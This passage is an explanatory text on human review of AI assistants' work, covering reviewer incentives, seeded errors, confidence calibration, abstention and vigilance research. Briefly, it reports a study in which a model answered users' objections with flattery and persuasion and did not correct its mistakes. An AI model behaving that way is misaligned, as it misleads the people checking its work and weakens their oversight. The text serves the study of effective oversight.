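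### When a better assistant makes the result worse

The escape rate is constant if the reviewer spends the planned time on each draft, even after finding an error. If they stop at the first error instead, slightly more errors escape as the assistant improves. Lijo calculates that the escape rate rises from 0.60% at a 30% error rate to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. This reviewer stops searching the remaining drafts once only 0.85% of them contain an error. At a 30% error rate, they have already found an error in almost a third of the drafts by then, so the 0.85% applies to fewer drafts.

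The escape rate also changes if an error becomes easier or harder to find as the search goes on. When Lijo tried detection curves of both kinds, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. The result about over-trust was more robust. In 11 of 12 comparisons with these curves, over-trust made the work faster and raised the escape rate, and in the other it neither slowed the work nor reduced the escape rate.

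A bigger problem is that the reviewer in the model counts all 600 minutes of an escaped error as their own loss. If they bore only 60 of those minutes, their threshold would be 5/50, or 10%. They would then stop checking any assistant that was wrong less than 10% of the time, although the organisation would want them to keep checking until the error rate fell below 0.85%.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study such a conflict of interest when the worker can delegate to the AI, with or without checking the result, and can also do the task by hand. Small changes in ability can make the worker switch abruptly between these three options, because in the basic model partial delegation is never better than both extremes.

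With their default values, a better AI can lower quality. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure. Suppose that working by hand takes effort worth 1.25 points and that the worker cannot spot the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker loses 1.4 points (10% of 14) by delegating, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 points by delegating, so the worker hands over the task and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. The institution values success 26 points more than failure and bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, so it loses 1.3 points from the lower success rate and saves less than 0.4 points in effort.

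Inattention cannot push the rate of undetected errors above the assistant's own error rate, but results can still be worse than before, because the assistant has replaced more accurate human work. This loss disappears once the assistant is more accurate than the worker, or if the worker and the institution have the same stakes. Workers who are good at checking can gain from the same assistant that makes others' results worse.

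Huang and colleagues show how to set the model's parameters using data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. These results fit the pattern, but the accuracy gap is only two cases, and the calculation was not meant to test the model.

### Paying reviewers for accuracy

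An employer could give reviewers a larger stake by paying them for accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that these incentives become more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organisations may respond by delaying a better AI, by relying on it without oversight, or by choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

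*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, puts the argument in a more general form. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the detection rate equals e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The employer pays a reward r for each output that is correct after review. The escape rate is p(1 − e), so the reviewer's expected gain per output is

r × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

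A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate rp and the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer therefore chooses e = rp, up to the maximum of 1.

| Error rate | Effort at a reward of 5 | Escape rate at a reward of 5 | Reward needed for effort 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 50 |

If the reward stays at 5 while the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the escape rate rises from zero to 5%. It then falls as the assistant improves further, but at a 1% error rate it is still higher than it was at 20%. The pattern differs from Lijo's constant escape rate because here a reviewer at full effort catches every error.

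To keep the reviewer's effort at 0.5, the reward must be 5 when the error rate is 10% and 50 when it is 1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output in both cases, but expected pay rises from 4.75 to 49.75 per output. Nearly all of that pay is for outputs that the assistant got right by itself.

Yin, Su and Li prove that any linear payment for accuracy, such as a fixed reward per correct output, must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given effort. They also cover more complicated rules, including bonuses for high scores, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay depends only on accuracy, it must still grow without bound, but the minimum growth they prove is much slower, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer.

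The proof for these other rules assumes that the pay rule stays the same as the error rate falls. An employer who can change the rule does better by paying only for error-free batches and making the batches longer as errors get rarer. In the example, a bonus of 7.9 for ten correct outputs in a row produces effort 0.5 at a 10% error rate, and a bonus of 82 for a hundred in a row produces the same effort at 1%. Expected pay is about 0.5 per output in both cases. But about 40% of batches would earn nothing. The employer would also have to know the error rate and find out whether every output was correct, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do.

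The theorems also assume that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine reviewers, it could pay 0.375 per output and deduct 50 for each escaped error at a 1% error rate. The reviewer would still choose effort 0.5, and average pay would be 0.125, just enough to cover the effort. At a 10% error rate, a fine of 5 would have the same effect. But a fine of 50 equals the base pay for about 133 outputs, and few employers could collect it. Professional liability or the threat of dismissal can work like a fine, but only if someone traces the error to the reviewer.

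Professional pride could replace some of the pay, depending on what the reviewer takes pride in. If they dislike letting errors through, they have less reason to check as the error rate falls, because their chance of preventing an error shrinks just as the expected reward does. But if they feel a duty to read every draft properly, their effort doesn't depend on p. The Wharton summary says that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurement.

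The theorems assume that the employer can't observe effort. An employer who could observe it would pay reviewers to check. Huang and colleagues find that workers check the AI's output in a wider range of cases when they are rewarded for checking. But software records which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, not whether the reviewer was attentive. Bainbridge noticed the same weakness in the logs that plant operators had to keep.

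### Seeded errors as an incentive

An employer can also make checking worthwhile by using a less reliable assistant, which gives reviewers more errors to find. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which human oversight of an imperfect AI works best if the AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep people alert. In that case, improving the AI can hurt the firm. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, contains a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better, so a better algorithm can lead to worse results from the human and AI together.

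The drawback of a worse assistant is that it makes more real errors, and the reviewer misses some of them. Yin, Su and Li propose seeded errors instead. The employer deliberately places wrong outputs among the others and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. Because the employer knows where these errors are, it can remove any the reviewer misses.

If a share ρ (rho) of outputs is seeded with errors and the bonus for catching one is b, the reviewer in the simple example gains ρbe − e²/2 per output and chooses e = ρb. With 5% of outputs seeded and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5. The assistant's error rate is not in the formula, so effort stays at 0.5 however good the assistant becomes. The expected bonus is 0.25 per output, whereas paying for accuracy at a 1% error rate costs 49.75. The reviewer must choose how carefully to check before knowing which outputs are seeded, so they also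 catch half of the real errors.

The employer can use fewer seeded errors if it raises the bonus. Seeding errors in 1% of outputs and offering a bonus of 50 leads to the same effort for the same expected payment. Preparing seeded errors also costs money, and the time reviewers spend on them produces no usable work.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the seeded errors by their appearance, because they can then collect the bonus and skim everything else. If they could recognise half of them, their effort on the remaining outputs would fall to about 0.26. Yin, Su and Li suggest two ways to make seeded errors. Altering correct outputs is easy to do at scale, but the results may not look like natural mistakes. Reusing the assistant's past mistakes solves this problem but requires a stock of corrected errors, and errors from an older model may not resemble its successor's.

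Seeded errors can be easier to find than real ones, even when reviewers can't tell which errors were planted. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of planted errors that used another company's figure, which left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. An employer that seeded only the easy kind would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch, and the reviewers would learn to look for duplicates.

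In the model, the reviewer has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus, and false alarms don't occur. If an employer instead paid for every seeded error flagged, a reviewer would earn the most by flagging everything without reading it. To prevent this, the employer would have to require a correction or charge for false alarms.

Yin, Su and Li also calculate that their full method, which combines seeded errors with a better way of choosing which items people label, cuts the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on election survey data and 70% on protein data. These savings assume that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts.

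## What a model's own confidence can and cannot reveal

Reviewers would have much less to do if the assistant marked the outputs most likely to be wrong. A language model can give each answer a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The score's usefulness depends on two separate properties. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Perfectly calibrated scores with no discrimination don't help reviewers find errors.

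### An assistant that is always 98% sure

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration with a definition that Dawid gave for weather forecasters in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the days with a forecast of t, it rains on about a share t of them, whatever t is. For an assistant's answers this becomes

P(answer is right | confidence = t) = t, for every t that the assistant uses

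Suppose an assistant writes the 500 summaries of company accounts from the first section, gets ten of them wrong, and gives every summary a confidence of 98%. Exactly 98% of the summaries are right, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated. But the ten wrong summaries have the same score as the 490 correct ones, so the reviewer learns the error rate without learning which summaries are wrong.

Another assistant also gets ten summaries wrong, but its confidence varies. It gives 84% to 50 summaries, of which 8 are wrong, and 99.6% to the other 450, of which 2 are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated too. A reviewer with time for 50 thorough checks gets very different results from the two:

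| | Constant confidence | Varying confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries to check | Any 50 | The 50 with low confidence |
| Errors caught, on average | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Checks per error found | 50 | About 6 |
| Escape rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |

At three minutes a check, this takes two and a half hours, compared with 25 hours for all 500.

The advantage remains if the reviewer is imperfect. The lenient reviewer from the first section would catch about 5 errors and raise about 4 false alarms by reading only the 50 low-confidence summaries, compared with about 6 errors and 49 false alarms by reading every summary. Roughly half of the reviewer's objections would then be right, instead of one in nine.

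Varying confidence also changes how long a reviewer should spend on each summary. At the costs in Lijo's example, the best policy with constant confidence is to check every summary for 4.3 minutes, which takes about 36 hours and leaves an escape rate of 0.85%. When confidence varies, the reviewer should instead spend about 15 minutes on each low-confidence summary and not check the rest, which takes about 12 hours and leaves an escape rate of 0.49%.

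Two errors remain among the 450 confident summaries, and a reviewer who checks only the low-confidence tenth will miss them.

### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

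ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Both assistants above have an ECE of zero. If the one with varying confidence gave 60% instead of 84%, and 90% instead of 99.6%, its ECE would rise to 0.11, but the reviewer could still pick out the same 50 summaries. Recalibration, which replaces each score with the share of right answers found at that score, would also correct the scores. It can't help the reviewer choose summaries when the score is constant, because they would all still have the same score.

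ECE is also too coarse for accurate assistants, since most of their scores fall into the top bin, between 90% and 100%. If half of the outputs had a confidence of 96.2% and half 99.8%, and 98% of each half were right, confidence would be 1.8 points too low in the first half and 1.8 points too high in the second. These errors would cancel out within the bin, and the ECE would be zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use two extreme cases in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show that calibration error doesn't measure how often a model invents things. A model that always gives 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right.

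The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every answer in a bin has the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence in bin b − share right in bin b)². It is zero for a calibrated model.
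- Resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (share right in bin b − overall share right)². It grows as the bins differ more in accuracy.
- Uncertainty = overall share right × overall share wrong. It depends only on the error rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

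| | Constant confidence | Varying confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0174 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The Brier scores differ by only 11%, although one assistant's confidence helps the reviewer find eight times as many errors in 50 checks. When errors are rare, a small improvement in the Brier score can therefore matter a great deal. AUROC shows the difference clearly. For the assistant with the more useful confidence scores, it is 0.86, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 under the bell-curve assumption of signal detection theory. Those scores separate wrong summaries from right ones about as well as the lenient reviewer does. But AUROC ignores the error rate and can make flags look more trustworthy than they are, since 42 of the 50 low-confidence summaries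 are correct.

### Token probabilities and the effect of post-training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation. The score measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. If a correct answer has several natural phrasings, each phrasing may get a low probability.

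*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that their probabilities were not well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was correct. The probability of the reply "true", called P(True), gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks.

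OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that later training can make a model less well calibrated. In a figure that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It is less so after reinforcement learning, part of the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. The training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Training would push the model to scale all its high probabilities up or down if that reduced the penalty, so a well-trained model has little left to gain from doing so. Post-training has other objectives, which do not push the model in this way.

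*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived lower limits on how often a calibrated text predictor must make errors, even if its training data contain none. In the later version by Kalai and colleagues, the error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training. This gives reviewers some reason to check first the details that few sources mention.

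Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%. The number of confident errors rose between 10 and 35 times. Part of that increase arises because the models became confident about far more answers, including right ones. The share of confident answers that were wrong, which follows from the published counts, is more useful to a reviewer:

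| Model | Wrong among confident answers, before | After | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Before post-training, answers with a confidence score of 95% or more were right about as often as the score implied. Afterwards, 10% to 26% of such answers were wrong, and a reviewer who skipped them would have missed those errors. The chat format explains some of the change, but three models also tested without it still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their untuned versions. The errors peaked for little-known subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Prompting and sampling methods removed at most about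 8% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the model's right answers.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also answered from memory and got more than half of the questions wrong, so the percentages do not apply to an assistant that works from a document and has a 2% error rate.

### Stated confidence

Many commercial assistants don't show token probabilities, but users can ask them for a confidence rating in words or numbers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer assistants 60 anonymised cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI, whose average confidence was 9.1, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2).

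Ten of the cases tested a 2018 change in the law, and accuracy on them fell to between 50% and 70%. Some depended on a point the courts had not settled, where a careful lawyer would have expressed doubt. But the prompt told the assistants to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which probably raised their stated confidence. John and colleagues warn that the rates apply only to this framing.

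Stated confidence was no better a guide on neurology exam questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5, −0.08 for ChatGPT-4o and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, none distinguishable from zero. These correlations measure something closer to discrimination, or whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, although the paper describes the result as poor calibration. An assistant that was right 98% of the time and always stated 98% confidence would be well calibrated but do no better on this measure. Either way, the result suggests that stated confidence gives a reviewer little help in choosing which answers to check.

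Challenging an answer can be equally uninformative. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery instead of correcting itself.

### Repeated samples and internal signals

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping the answers by meaning, and it rises as they spread over more groups. It needs no access to the model's internals, but takes several times as much computation. It also misses any error that the model repeats. Huang and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 afterwards, which is barely better than chance.

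Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing any particular answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

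Huang and colleagues compared a model's confident right and wrong answers layer by layer and found no early sign of the errors. Both kinds of answer emerged only in about the last 15% of the layers. But they did this by converting each layer's activations into next-token predictions, and a trained probe might find a signal that this method misses.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which of a model's answers to release. It took the question and the proposed answer as input and learned from 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. The researchers compared it with a filter based on the model's own P(True), using general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. The P(True) filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were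 wrong. Out of 100 questions, the selector would give users about 26 right answers instead of 16, with about the same number of wrong ones.

On another set of factual questions, however, releasing the answers the selector chose scored worse than answering nothing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also found that confidence adjusted on one question set could do worse on another than a simple instruction to answer or abstain. A reviewer therefore has to test a confidence score on the kind of work it will be used for. At an error rate of 2%, even 1,000 thoroughly checked outputs provide only about 20 errors for that test.

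### Abstention and the answers it withholds

If a model can identify its doubtful answers, it could replace them with "I don't know" instead of leaving them for the reviewer to find. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or an "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess might be right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose models that guess.

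Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when the probability p of being correct is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for an error is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

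In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple form of abstention on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The questions were the SimpleQA set that Oumi also used for Google's AI Overviews. The results per 100 questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores, were:

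| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with abstention | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The method avoided between two and four wrong answers for every right one it withheld. Yet all four models would have dropped in a ranking by accuracy, which is the obstacle to expect from the argument about incentives. The experiment can't show how much accuracy scores have shaped the models that companies release.

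Results from two smaller OpenAI models give another estimate of how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When prompted to always guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining thus withheld about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. The older o4-mini, which hardly ever abstained, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. On accuracy alone it would rank above GPT-5-mini, despite making almost four times as many errors.

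Withholding doubtful summaries is much less attractive when an assistant is rarely wrong. If the assistant with varying confidence withheld its 50 doubtful summaries, its users would lose 42 correct ones to avoid 8 errors, or about 5 for each error. With an assistant whose confidence is constant, they would lose 49 correct summaries for each error avoided, because it could only choose which summaries to withhold at random. Sending doubtful summaries to a reviewer avoids this loss and takes only the time needed to check them.

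Developers can train a model to abstain more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduces wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models. But a model that often abstains isn't necessarily doing so based on its chance of being right. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with stated confidence thresholds for answering. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

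Without the line, some versions also contradicted themselves. On up to 40% of the questions, a version declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by never answering. A user who asks an assistant to "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore can't count on at least 90% of its answers being right.

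### Systematic and scattered errors

Whether asking again can expose an error depends on whether the model would repeat it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If a model gets a task right with probability q, its expected squared error is 1 − q, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − q)², and the variance, q(1 − q). The share of error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, is therefore q. A task that the model always fails contributes only bias. If the model fails one time in ten, 90% of the error is variance.

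Two assistants with the same 2% error rate can differ completely in this respect. Suppose one always fails on the same 20 of 1,000 tasks and the other has a 2% chance of failing on any task. The user runs every task twice and checks only those where the two results disagree:

| | Always fails on the same 20 tasks | 2% chance of failing on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of error from variance | 0% | 98% |
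| Tasks where the two runs disagree | 0 | About 39 |
| Errors in the first run that this exposes | 0 of 20 | Nearly all of 20 |

A second run cuts the reviewer's work from 1,000 checks to 39 when errors are scattered, but when they are systematic it gives the reviewer false confidence, because the two runs agree on all 20 errors.

Hägele and colleagues estimated how much of the error came from variance for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually from at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, coding and safety tests. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because the models tended to reason longer on hard questions. But even on the same question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate.

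Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more scattered on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On routine work, a better model may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that a second run is less likely to expose.

Averaging repeated answers from o4-mini reduced their variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but did not change the bias. Averaging four answers would therefore remove about three quarters of the variance. Letting the model reason more, by raising its reasoning budget, had a much smaller effect on the variance.

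The results differ for short factual questions. In the two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues, the comparison missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Huang and colleagues took the questions that their post-trained models had got wrong with high confidence and asked each one ten more times. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the identical wrong answer. This figure overstates how often models repeat errors in general, because they usually repeat answers to which they assign a very high probability.

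Asking the assistant the same question several times is a more promising check on a long calculation or a piece of code than on a name or a date, for which the reviewer needs an independent source. Systematic errors can still surprise users, who may not know which tasks the assistant always fails. But once someone finds such an error, they can add it to a list that remains useful until the provider changes the model. Scattered errors can't be listed this way, because an assistant that handled a task correctly yesterday may fail on it today. A successful trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

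Comparing repeated runs is hardest for AI agents that act in the world. Hägele and colleagues found the most scattered errors in agents' long chains of actions, but once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, the user usually can't reset the situation and run the agent again.

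## Laboratory experiments on monitoring reliable machines

When nobody can rerun a machine's work and its confidence score gives no warning of errors, a person has to monitor it. Psychologists have studied such monitoring since the 1940s, mostly with dials, flight simulators and pictures of luggage. Because the researchers create every failure, they know how many the observers missed, information that employers rarely have.

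### The decline of attention over time

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described a test he had devised because radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. Observers watched a blank clock face for two hours while its pointer moved one step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened only occasionally. They caught a smaller share of the double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a process in which very little happens.

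Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review later research that confirms the decline for rare and unpredictable signals. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. Their argument does not establish how much an ordinary observer misses, which an employer needs to know.

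One explanation for the decline is that monitoring is stressful and uses up mental resources; another is that it is boring, so people start to think about something else. Studies cited by Gouraud and colleagues estimate that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly approaches in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, they reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time and missed 25% of the altitude crossings they had to monitor.

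*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether more reliable machines make minds wander more. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised automation of varying reliability, and the study found that mind wandering did not depend on reliability. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the pilots' minds may have wandered because they had nothing to do, and an unreliable machine can leave its supervisor idle too.

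### Constant and varying reliability

Mackworth's observers did all the detecting themselves, but someone who supervises an automated system only has to catch what it misses, and may come to rely on it too much. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for faults. The system's reliability (the share of faults it detected) either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the faults it missed than people whose system's reliability varied.

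*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment with 24 adults that used the same design. Four gauges developed a total of 16 faults in every ten-minute block. Normally the system lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press the right key. If they didn't, the simulation corrected the fault.

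| Reliability of the system | Faults it corrects per block | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high (87.5%) | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low (56.25%) | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The constant and varying groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, the varying group caught more than 80% of failures, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Rates also stayed low under constant reliability in the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the varying group's level.

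The researchers explained the difference using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and that view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves in the same way. A system whose reliability keeps changing prevents the view from becoming fixed.

Within the constant-reliability group, people whose system failed seven times per block did not do significantly better than people whose system failed twice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of constant reliability than about the effect of rare failures. With 24 participants spread over all the conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment in which people did catch more failures when reliability was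 lower, but even with the least reliable systems they caught fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand.

If the detection rate is the same at both reliability levels, the better system leaves fewer faults uncorrected. For example, if everyone in the constant group caught 40% of failures, they would miss 4.2 faults per block with the 56.25% system and 1.2 with the 87.5% system. Poor monitoring would have reduced the benefit of the better system but not reversed it.

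In the 1993 study, participants who only monitored the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or varied. Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency involves shifting attention from the automated task to manual ones. It therefore matters whether an employer sets aside time for a reviewer to check outputs or adds the checking to a full day's work.

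Another experiment in the 1992 report shows how much people can miss when they divide their attention. Groups of six people did two tasks by hand while a third was automated, and the researchers asked them to note any irregularities in the automation. People reported half of the slow drifts when the steering was automated, 40% of the delayed reactions when the gauge monitoring was automated, and 25% of the late pump shut-offs when the fuel system was automated. They reported from memory afterwards, so they may have noticed some of the other irregularities and forgotten them.

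### Single failures and very high reliability

A system that misses one fault in eight is unreliable by aviation standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even at a reliability of 99% or more, but they did not test systems that reliable.

In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a single failure in a half-hour session. When people also had other tasks, fewer noticed a failure near the end of the session than one near the start. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, combined a manual flight task with automated displays that people had to monitor for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them. Practice usually has the opposite effect, and this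 result is a reason to distrust short trials of a new assistant in which reviewers do well.

Experiments with a single failure are realistic but imprecise, because each participant provides only one result. If 12 out of 24 people notice the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 29% to 71%. A comparison of two groups of this size would detect only very large differences. Some real systems also fail too rarely for any experiment to reproduce their failure rate. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

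### The prevalence effect

Researchers who study visual search can collect far more data on rare events, because each search takes only a few seconds. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in artificial images of baggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose four-fold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This prevalence effect also appears when people look for a letter T among Ls, and it affects trained radiologists and airport security officers too. Their targets are rarer than those in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1%.

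In the terms of signal detection theory, the cause could be lower sensitivity or a more reluctant criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives the averages for 141 people who searched under both conditions, from which the sensitivity, the criterion and the number of missed targets follow:

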